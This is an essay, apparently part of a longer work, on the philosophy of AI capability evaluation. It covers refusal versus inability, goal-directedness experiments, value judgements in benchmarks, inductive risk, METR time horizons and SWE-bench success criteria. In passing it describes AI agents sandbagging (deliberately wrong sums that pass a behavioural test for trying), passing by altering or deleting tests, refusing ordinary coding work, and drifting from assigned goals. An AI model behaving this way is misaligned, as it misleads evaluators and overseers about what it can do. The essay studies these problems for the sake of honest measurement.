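Harding and Sharadin would measure reliability only on outputs directed at the task. If the evaluator finds that neither the altered tests nor the refusal was directed at fixing the bug, only the clean fix and the ugly fix remain. Both give correct dates, so the success rate rises from 50% to 100%. Two attempts are very little evidence, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

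The evaluator has to judge which changes are relevant, which depends on the ability they have in mind and where people will use the model. Harding and Sharadin also admit that behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best, and that an evaluator may have to examine the model's internal workings. But the evaluator is judging incomplete evidence, like someone identifying an oak from its leaves, and this doesn't involve approving of what the agent was doing.

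### Refusal and deliberate failure

Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its possible outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model trained this way produces hate speech much less often, but Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that it usually keeps the ability to produce it. RLHF involves far fewer updates to the model's parameters than the earlier training did, a little further training undoes it, and certain prompts bypass it. They conclude that RLHF mostly changes how often a model tries, and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. On this view, an estimate of ability should not count a refusal as a failed attempt.

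There is some evidence that inability rarely leads to refusal. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports a test of whether models decline reasoning problems that are too hard for them. With ordinary prompts, only DeepSeek-V3.2 showed any spontaneous self-doubt, in less than 1% of cases. The other models gave answers, many of them wrong. If models that cannot solve a problem nearly always answer anyway, a refusal probably has a cause other than inability. The result concerns reasoning problems, and agents that use tools may behave differently.

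Some models also hold back without refusing outright. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) places models on a scale from diffidence to overconfidence and notes that those at the diffident end may withhold correct answers. A grader who counts only correct answers would underestimate what these models can do.

A model's refusals are harder to interpret if they have no exceptions. Harding and Sharadin imagine that RLHF worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, even though it would be natural to say it had lost the ability. Philosophers had already raised this problem about people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. One solution is to say that someone has an ability only if an action that would lead to success is practically available to them. For a model that only writes text, Harding and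 Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

The line between "won't" and "can't" is partly a matter of degree, and the strength of the evidence depends on what the evaluator did to get the model to try. A single refusal of an ordinary request is very weak evidence that the model can't do the task, but the evidence is considerably stronger if the model still refuses after months of skilled prompting and retraining.

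A user may need to know something different again. Harding and Sharadin consider a content filter that blocks every harmful output before anyone sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but lacks that ability as deployed with the filter. Similarly, if a company's invoicing agent always refuses to touch the code, it doesn't help the company to know that the agent could have fixed the bug.

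Deliberate underperformance, which evaluators often call sandbagging, is more troublesome because it can look like an honest attempt. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system might fail a safety-relevant test because failing serves another of its goals.

The simple behavioural test for trying can misclassify such a case. Suppose a model works out every sum correctly and then adds one, so it answers 58 when asked for 23 + 34. Its answer changes to 59 when 23 becomes 24, and stays at 58 when the evaluator only rewords the question. The model's answers meet both conditions for being directed at addition, but they are always wrong. An evaluator who relied on the test alone would conclude that the model had tried to add and failed.

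Harding and Sharadin's definition can do better than their test because it depends on the best explanation of the output. "It adds the numbers and then adds one" explains the answers far better than "it is bad at adding", but the evaluator has to think of the better explanation. If a model made scattered mistakes at the rate of a weaker model, there would be no obvious pattern, and the evaluator might need to examine the model's internal workings or find a prompt under which the mistakes disappeared.

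One such prompt would be enough, since the definition requires success in only some set of background conditions. Reliable success that is not a coincidence therefore shows that a model has an ability, but reliable failure shows that it lacks one only if the evaluator also has reason to think that the model was trying and that better conditions would not have helped. The competence–performance distinction from cognitive science leads to the same caution about people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording.

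### Anscombe's shopping list

All this assumes that it matters whether the agent has taken up the goal. A case in section 32 of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) seems to show that it doesn't. Frost (2012) quotes the case in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*.

In Anscombe's example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe adds that the relation between the list and the man's purchases is the same whether he wrote the list or his wife gave it to him.

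So a grader can use an assigned standard to identify a mistake just as well as a standard that somebody sets for themselves. This supports the idea that the grader can judge an attempt without asking where the goal came from. The comparison also helps to separate two kinds of error in an evaluation. The success criterion is like the shopper's list, so the agent's code is at fault if it does not match the criterion. The record of the attempt is like the detective's list, and any mismatch with what the agent did is an error in the record.

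But the man in the example is using the list to shop. Suppose he instead puts his wife's list in his pocket and goes to buy paint. His basket does not match the list, but it would be odd to call the missing butter a mistake in his shopping. Frost describes a mistake in performance as doing something that rules out what one has in mind to do. On that account, the man makes such a mistake only if he meant to buy butter. The list is enough to show a mismatch, which is all a conditional success claim requires, but "he tried to buy butter and failed" also depends on what he was doing.

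Anscombe also stipulated that the mismatch "alone constitutes a mistake", which rules out errors in the list itself. An evaluator cannot assume that the instructions are free of errors. If the wife wanted butter but wrote "margarine", a husband who brings margarine has followed his instructions. So has an agent that satisfies a wrong test in the accounting program.

### Employees, players and toasters

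People often take up goals set by others. An employee may spend a week on a report she would never have thought of writing, and an exam candidate answers questions he didn't choose. Both can try and fail at these tasks as fully as they could at goals of their own.

Games show how little the origin of a goal matters. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that to play a game is to pursue an outcome by the inefficient means its rules allow, and to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees to get it there with a club, although carrying it would be easier. C. Thi Nguyen added in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that many players take up the goal of winning only for the sake of the struggle. They care about winning during the game and drop that goal afterwards.

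These examples show that a person can adopt an assigned goal as their own. The relevant question is therefore whether the person adopted the goal, not where it came from, and there is usually evidence to answer it. An employee who has accepted a task looks for another way when the first one is blocked. A player who has stopped trying to win makes moves that would make no sense if he were trying. An examiner gives a blank paper no marks, but a teacher who knows that the candidate left it blank in protest against the exam will not infer that he knew none of the answers.

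Because developers train models to follow instructions, there is reason to expect that an agent will often adopt the goal it is given, but it may not do so in a particular attempt.

Tools raise a different objection, because people judge them by standards without assuming that the tools have adopted those standards. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach argued that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it goes with, so nobody can tell what makes a knife good without knowing what a knife is. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this idea in *Normativity* (2008), arguing that for some kinds of thing, such as toasters, what the thing is determines the standard for a good one. A toaster that burns every slice is a bad toaster regardless of anyone's preferences, even though it has no purposes of its own.

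An evaluator can judge an agent in this way, and the verdict will still be a characterizing judgement in Nagel's sense. But while we can tell what a toaster ought to do from what it is, the same AI model may fix code and book flights, so the standard has to come from the task. "Fixing a bug" supplies a standard, since a bug that is still there has not been fixed, but "improving the program" supplies much less of one. A standard that follows from what the task is may be called task-internal.

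Inferring inability from failure also works better for toasters than for AI agents. If a toaster has power and someone presses the lever, but it doesn't heat up, an observer can conclude that it is broken without considering whether it understood the request and chose not to comply.

### Whether language models pursue the goals they are given

Whether a model takes up an assigned goal is partly an empirical question. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from ability. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compared how well it did with how well it could have done:

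GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-use performance − random performance)

"Full-use performance" is what the model would achieve if it applied everything it can do. The score is 1 if the model made full use of its abilities and 0 if it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can score 1 even if it never builds the tallest tower, because the score compares its performance with what its own abilities allow.

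The experiments took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as equal as possible.
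- Plan and execute: also build those two towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues estimated how well each model would perform a task if it made full use of its abilities. They first tested the model on the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that performed each part within the whole task as well as the model had performed it separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

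Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a suboptimal tower without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

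Goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness on it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on a larger task that included building. An evaluator who saw only the larger task would have underestimated what those two models could do.

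The length of a conversation might itself make models perform worse. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain their weaker performance on the whole task. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did not come close to using its full abilities.

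These results show that models can fall short of what their performance on the parts would predict. It is less certain that they do so because they lack anything like effort. A model might be able to do each part but coordinate them badly, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed. They also note that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. In that case, the experiment would have measured the model's pursuit of only one of its two goals.

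The method also doesn't detect consistent underperformance. It measures ability by performance on the small tasks, which works only if models try on them. A model that held back equally on the small tasks and the full task would get a high score for goal-directedness and a low estimate of its ability.

In a later experiment, Arghal and colleagues gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model succeeded in all 100 runs when it needed a key to open a door on the way. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. A grader that checked only the final square would have passed nearly every run without detecting these detours.

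They also looked for signs of a purpose inside the model. They could reconstruct a rough map from its internal activity, with positions for the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence could support the claim "it tried and failed" better than behaviour alone. If an agent walks steadily towards where its internal map puts the goal, and the map is wrong, it is reasonable to say that it was heading for the goal and missed.

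Agents may also stop pursuing a goal partway through a task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted from it when researchers started them off with a record of a weaker agent that had already done so. An agent's behaviour may therefore aim at different things at different points in one attempt.

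Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour may fit all three goals equally well, and the measurement will depend on which goals the researcher listed. They conclude that such measures only show how well a formal model fits the system.

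Judges seem able to identify what an agent is trying to do over small steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested how well they could identify which subgoal an agent was pursuing at a given step of a computer task. Human judges scored 98.4%, and the best AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97.0%. These scores suggest that purposes don't depend entirely on who is judging, though recognising a step towards a known subgoal is much easier than finding an agent's overall purpose.

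An evaluator rarely needs to know an agent's exact aim. They can conclude that an agent is unable to fix an invoice bug without knowing whether it was aiming for correct dates, a working program or a satisfied customer, because all three require fixing the bug. But they do need to rule out aims that the agent could achieve without fixing it, such as a report of forty passing tests.

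## Values in choosing a capability and in accepting a result

Suppose an evaluator has ruled out every misleading aim, and every verdict of success or failure is a plain fact. The evaluator must still decide which ability the verdicts are evidence of, and whether they are enough to conclude that the agent has it. Some philosophers argue that people cannot make these two decisions without relying on values.

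### What benchmarks share with IQ tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric for scoring them. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable. They compare benchmarks with IQ tests because both rank performance on tasks that people chose, and scholars have long studied the values behind IQ tests.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a thick concept, like cruelty, because calling people intelligent both describes and praises them. Measuring intelligence requires deciding which abilities belong to it. They think this decision depends on which abilities people value, and that this is why definitions vary between cultures and experts within one culture disagree.

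Some psychologists hope to avoid the problem by measuring a statistical quantity. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman estimated a hidden factor, called *g*, that accounts for the variation the tasks share. A researcher can calculate *g* without any opinion about what intelligence is. But psychologists also study how people differ on narrower groups of tasks, such as those that use working memory, and on single tasks, such as repeating a string of digits. They disagree about how to group the tasks, and some worry that even *g* depends on which tasks are in the test.

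Benchmark makers face similar choices. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, averages the scores from eight tasks. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a later benchmark, includes the detection of toxic language, and its makers said openly that social considerations guided their choice of tasks.

Even a simple average requires weights. Suppose agent A fixes 90% of bugs and resolves 50% of customer complaints, while agent B fixes 60% and resolves 80%. With equal weights, both score 70%. With the same verdicts on individual attempts, counting bugs double puts A ahead by 77% to 67%, while counting complaints double puts B ahead by 73% to 63%.

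The makers of a benchmark also have to decide what its scores should predict. This affects construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work, outcomes that matter because people value them. The makers of a coding benchmark might want its scores to predict how many bugs an agent will fix, or how much time the agent will save a maintainer. A test that predicts one well may predict the other badly.

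Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also worry that benchmark results can be self-fulfilling. If the popular benchmarks suit neural networks, researchers will put more money and effort into neural networks, which will then do even better, while other kinds of model fall behind. Nobody knows how well the alternatives would perform with the same investment.

These are good reasons to think that values influence which benchmarks exist and how people summarise the results. But Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical values" broadly, to include any view about which outcomes are more worth bringing about, so even preferring to test bug-fixing rather than poetry counts as an ethical choice. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also list success and failure alongside approval and disapproval as examples of evaluation. Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising judgements separates the two pairs. A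 person can report that B resolved 80% of complaints without approving of anything.

### Mixed claims

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, gives a more exact account of how values can be part of a finding. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it meets two conditions:

- It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
- The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person.)

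One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Some psychologists define well-being as happiness, others as life satisfaction or functioning well. A long commute might make people less happy from hour to hour without making them less satisfied with their lives, so the claim could be true on one definition and false on another. To choose a definition, a researcher has to take a view about what it means for a life to go well.

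Some claims about AI models are mixed in this sense, such as the claim that more time to reason improves a model's medical advice, because people disagree about how much a patient's comfort matters compared with a longer life. The same claim about multiplication isn't mixed, since nobody's values affect what 23 × 34 equals. Claims about bug-fixing are somewhere in between. A wrong date on an invoice is a bug by almost anyone's standard, but whether slow code counts as a bug may depend on who has to wait for it.

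Alexandrova considers Nagel the most explicit opponent of mixed claims. His approach would change the commuting claim to "if well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes go with lower well-being", which has the same form as a conditional success claim.

Alexandrova thinks that scientists should keep some mixed claims. One of her reasons, according to Holroyd's *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, is that Nagel's approach ignores or devalues what scientists know about values. Someone who has studied children for decades may know a good deal about what is good for a child. A maintainer likewise learns from experience what makes a repair good, and concluding only that "relative to the forty tests, the attempt succeeded" leaves this knowledge out. In a later post, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she describes scientists who say that it isn't their job to work out what true well-being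 is, and calls this attitude a big mistake.

Holroyd answers that scientists can still explain in their articles why they chose a definition. They only have to state the definition in the conclusion, which also protects readers from error. Suppose an economist asks people which class they belong to and finds a strong correlation between class and lifetime saving. Another economist, who defines class by occupation, might wrongly use that finding to support a claim about occupations. A conclusion conditional on the first economist's definition makes this mistake less likely and suggests a further study.

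Another objection is that the definitions themselves contain thick words, so the researcher would have to keep adding conditions forever. Holroyd replies that researchers can remove value judgements from their main conclusions even if they can't remove all of them. This seems right for agents too. "A maintainer would accept the change" is less precise than "all forty tests pass", but it tells a reader much more than "the agent did well".

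Alexandrova worries about researchers who don't notice the values in their measures, or who impose them on people with good reason to reject them. She proposes that researchers identify those values, check whether their results survive disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. An evaluator could test whether a result survives by scoring the same attempts under several criteria. The invoice example fails this test badly, because its success rate depended heavily on the criterion.

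### Whether the choice of a definition biases the finding

Nagel's point about the physiologist's choice of subject applies equally to a researcher who studies free markets because he values them. His reason for choosing the subject does not affect whether the evidence supports his conclusions.

Choosing a definition differs from choosing a topic because it can make answers to different questions look like answers to the same one. A researcher who studies free markets and one who studies body temperature do not seem to contradict each other. But two evaluators who both measure "bug-fixing" in the invoice example could report 75% and 25% because they define it differently, and a reader who sees only the figures will think one of them has made a mistake.

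The conflict disappears if both evaluators state their definitions. Holroyd argues that the science is still not free of values, because the economist needed values to choose a definition of class, and the conditional statement only moves those values back a step. This is true, but once the definition is part of the claim, choosing a definition amounts to choosing which question to answer, and Nagel had already accepted that values play a role there. Alexandrova also distinguishes values that set a research agenda from the values in mixed claims. So Nagel's reply covers the choice of a definition as long as people who repeat the result also repeat the definition, but it doesn't cover the bare claim that an agent "can fix 75% of bugs".

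The evaluator must also not choose the definition to get a particular result. A company could score its agent under ten definitions of bug-fixing and publish only the most flattering score. That score might be accurate, but it would give readers a false impression of the agent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2004) argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values may legitimately guide research, but not drive it towards a predetermined conclusion.

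Anderson denies that people who bring values to research must hold them dogmatically. She points to the millions of committed Communists in Eastern Europe who changed their minds after finding out what life under Communism was like. Similarly, an evaluator who thinks that passing tests is all that matters may reconsider after seeing an agent pass by deleting the checks.

### The same answers under different theories of capability

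In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson also examined how much the choice of a theory of capability affects the results. They tested seven open-source language models on eight kinds of task, with questions in several wordings, and analysed the results under four theories.

Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. One Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and recognising sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

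The other two theories treat capability as a set of skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. Jo and Wilson used a version in which a model needs every relevant skill to answer correctly, apart from slips and lucky guesses:

P(correct) = 1 − s if the model has all the skills, and g if it lacks any of them

Here s is the probability of a slip and g is the probability of a lucky guess (unrelated to Spearman's g factor). A Bayesian network skill model adds links between skills, so that one can depend on another.

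These two theories produced different estimates of the language models' social reasoning. The language models did badly at recommending films, a task that the researchers had classed as a test of social reasoning. In the diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could account for the poor scores, so the estimates of that skill fell. The network also included world knowledge, so a lack of knowledge could account for many of the errors, and the estimates of social reasoning were much higher.

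An evaluator of the invoice agent could face the same problem. The agent may fail to fix the bug because it does not understand the code or because it does not know the rule for leap years. If the evaluator's theory includes only the skill of understanding code, the evaluator will count every failure against that skill.

This choice involves judgement, but it need not involve ethical values. Researchers can investigate whether the models lacked world knowledge or social reasoning by asking them about films. They may prefer a theory because it is simple or predicts new answers well. Philosophers call simplicity and predictive accuracy epistemic values, and hardly anyone objects to their role in science.

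Jo and Wilson don't think any of the theories is best for every purpose. They want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the results hold under other theories. Evidence can help with most of these, but what a higher score should mean depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know.

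### How the cost of a mistake affects the standard of proof

Even with an agreed definition and theory, evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists, who accept or reject hypotheses, must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be in an ethical sense. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

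People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Decision theory makes the argument precise. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the agent can do a certain task. Let a be the loss from accepting that it can when it can't, b the loss from denying that it can when it can, and zero the loss from a correct conclusion.

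| | The agent can do it | The agent can't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that it can | 0 | a |
| Deny that it can | b | 0 |

The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)a, because the evaluator is wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of denying is pb. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)a < pb

a < p(a + b)

p > a / (a + b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so the evaluator can measure both in any unit. The zeros are also a convenience, because if correct conclusions bring benefits, a and b become the differences in value between the right conclusion and the wrong one.

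Suppose two people read the same evaluation of an AI agent. A buyer wants to let the agent fix bugs in accounting software without supervision, and wrongly trusting it would be four times as bad for the buyer as wrongly turning it down. A hazard assessor wants to know whether the agent can break into computer networks, and missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. The evidence makes it 60% likely that the agent has each ability.

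| | a | b | Accept if p is above | Expected cost of accepting at p = 0.6 | Expected cost of denying at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Hazard assessor | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The buyer should conclude that the agent can't do the job, at least for now, and the assessor should conclude that it can, without either misreading the evidence. A threshold of 0.5 isn't neutral, because it is right only for someone for whom both mistakes are equally bad.

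### Reporting only the probability

One response is that the evaluator should report the 60% and let the buyer and the assessor draw their own conclusions. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should do this and never accept or reject hypotheses.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the batch is free of active virus, which may be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" which use people have in mind. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will therefore make the wrong decision for either the doctor or the vet. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for the vet.

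Jeffrey's point applies especially well to benchmarks, because the people who publish them usually don't know who will use the results. It also fits how evaluators often work. "The agent passed 30 of 50 attempts" is more useful to both the buyer and the assessor than "the agent can do it".

Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the further hypothesis that the probability is 0.6. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science. A textbook on electrodynamics states Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving the probability that they are true.

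To arrive at a figure such as 60%, an evaluator must assume that the grading program works and that the agent didn't find the answers online. The evaluator could estimate the probability of these things, but that estimate would rest on assumptions too. Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived Rudner's argument, thinks the consequences of error also matter at these earlier stages. Elliott (2011) explains in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* that she extends the argument to how scientists characterise evidence and interpret results. For example, if a transcript leaves it unclear whether the agent really broke into a network, a hazard assessor has a reason, which a buyer of security software lacks, to count the attempt as a success.

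Jeffrey's advice is still useful. If 30 attempts clearly succeeded, 15 clearly failed and 5 were doubtful, an evaluator can report all three numbers and let readers decide how to count the doubtful ones. The evaluator's view of how bad a mistake would be then matters much less, though it may still affect which attempts seem doubtful.

Sometimes an evaluator has to do more than report numbers. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers. Part of Steele's case concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. For example, if a regulator requires evaluators to rate each agent's risk as low, medium or high, an evaluator with a borderline result has to choose a category, and rating the risk too low may do much more or much less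 harm than rating it too high.

### Accepting a claim and acting on it

Nagel accepted part of the error-cost argument. He imagined an experimenter who tests a new batch of medicine on a hundred guinea pigs, three of which become gravely ill. If the experimenter wrongly concludes that the medicine is safe, people may die, and if he wrongly concludes that it is toxic, the manufacturer loses money. Nagel agreed that any reasonable rule for deciding this case presupposes appraising judgements.

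But Nagel denied that every inquiry is like this. A theoretical physicist deciding between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may have nothing at stake except a commitment to careful work. Nagel concluded that statistical theory cannot settle whether special values affect the assessment of evidence, and that people have to look at actual inquiries to find out.

By that test, some agent evaluations resemble the physicist's problem, since a mistake about whether an agent can cross a grid does little harm. Many others resemble the medicine because, as Kirgis and colleagues noted, benchmark scores affect decisions about release and deployment.

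Isaac Levi's *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) defends value-neutrality in another way, by distinguishing accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for some practical purpose. Levi argued that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of inference and then need no further value judgements to decide which hypotheses to accept. On this view, an evaluator who follows the field's usual standard can decide whether to accept a result without considering how an error would affect the buyer or the assessor.

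A shared standard keeps an evaluator's personal preferences out of the result, but somebody had to choose the standard. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that says researchers commonly use significance levels of 1%, 5% and 0.3%, and that there is "nothing sacred" about these values. A convention may suit most purposes and still be wrong for a hazard assessor, who has to act before the evidence of danger reaches the usual level.

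Douglas also answers that a scientist who makes a public statement as an authority is already taking an action. An evaluator may privately believe whatever the evidence supports, but publishing the claim "this agent can't break into networks" is an action, and other people will rely on the claim.

The two positions are closer than their names suggest. Anderson points out that even the most orthodox defenders of value-free science let values determine how certain people must be of a theory before they use it to guide action. These defenders could therefore accept that the buyer and the assessor need different thresholds. The remaining dispute is whether a published claim about an agent's abilities is pure science or already advice.

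### Wanting a result to be true

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recalls that philosophers tried to protect science from cultural bias by letting only reason and evidence justify theories. She rejects the ideal of value-free science but still limits what values may do, so the argument from the consequences of error need not let evaluators believe whatever suits them.

According to Elliott, Douglas distinguishes between a direct role for values, in which they are themselves reasons to accept a claim, and an indirect role, in which they help determine how much evidence is enough. Douglas thinks ethical and political values should very rarely play a direct role in assessing claims. Carl Hempel had earlier argued that values cannot be evidence for a hypothesis, but that the rules for accepting one depend on the value of the possible outcomes.

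The formula stays within this limit because the costs affect the threshold a/(a + b) but not p. A company that has spent a lot of money on an agent may badly want it to be able to fix bugs, but wanting this doesn't make it more likely that the agent can.

Elliott doubts that other people can use the distinction to police scientists. Suppose two assessors both announce that an agent with p = 0.15 can break into networks. One set the threshold at 0.1 because a missed danger would be terrible. The other wanted a reason to ban the agent and would have announced the same thing if p had been 0.05. Readers can't tell from the announcements which assessor is which. They could judge the assessors better if both had published the probability, the threshold and their reasons for choosing it.

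### Time horizons and the reliability bar

The results of one widely used measure of AI agents can depend heavily on the choice of threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task.

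METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, in many cases by timing people who attempt it. It then runs the agent on the tasks, most of which involve software, and records the successes. Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time that a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β indicates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. To find the horizon for another success rate r, one solves for t:

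t = h × ((1 − r)/r)^(1/β)

An imaginary agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 × (0.2/0.8), or 1 hour. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes and its 10% horizon is 36 hours.

The gap can be large for real models too. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR gave the 50% figure as a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

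The reliability bar is part of the claim, as in "this agent succeeds at least 80% of the time on one-hour tasks", whereas Rudner's threshold is how confident somebody must be before accepting that claim. For example, a person could be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is at least 80%.

The two coincide when somebody has to decide about a single attempt. If the imaginary agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, then the hypothesis "it will complete this task" has an 80% probability of being true. The buyer with a = 4 and b = 1 should therefore give it only tasks that take a person less than an hour. The hazard assessor with a = 1 and b = 9 should be concerned about attacks that would take a person up to 36 hours. The risk is higher if an attacker can try repeatedly, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent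 attempts.

There are statistical reasons to prefer a 50% success rate, regardless of how much a failure would matter to anyone. Very high success rates are hard to estimate, partly because a few faulty tasks can distort them. If one task in fifty is impossible by mistake, even a perfect agent will succeed on only 98%, and a 99% horizon will mostly reflect the faults. But a buyer may need a success rate that is harder to measure. A buyer who reads "16 hours" as the length of job that Claude Mythos Preview can safely take on is relying on a 50% success rate when they need 80% or more.

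METR can report both horizons without endorsing either success threshold, which is close to what Jeffrey recommended. Readers can also use the fitted values of h and β to calculate the horizon for a success rate they choose, although the hazard assessor may need to extend the curve well beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

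## How benchmarks define success in writing, and what audits found

METR's readers can choose the success rate they care about, but the task designers decided what counted as a success on each task. The makers of several leading agent benchmarks have published exactly what an agent has to do to pass. Auditors have since found that agents could sometimes pass without doing the task, and that correct work sometimes failed.

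### Tests that must newly pass and tests that must still pass

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used coding benchmark, closely resembles the invoice example. It contains 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 popular Python projects. Somebody had already addressed each issue with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that the project accepted. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before that change, and has to write its own change.

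The evaluators then run tests from the files that the accepted pull request had altered. They sort these tests into two lists:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the accepted change and passed after it. They check whether the model has resolved the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after. They check whether the model has broken something that used to work.

An attempt succeeds only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. In the invoice program, the two failing tests would be on the FAIL_TO_PASS list and the other 38 on the PASS_TO_PASS list. A typical SWE-bench task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. In 60% of tasks, whether the issue counts as resolved depends on a single new test.

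Jimenez and colleagues name intermediate results, such as "partially resolved", but count none of them as a success. A change that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature scores the same as a change that does nothing. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses the same rule, on the grounds that it captures every kind of breakdown, including less obvious ones.

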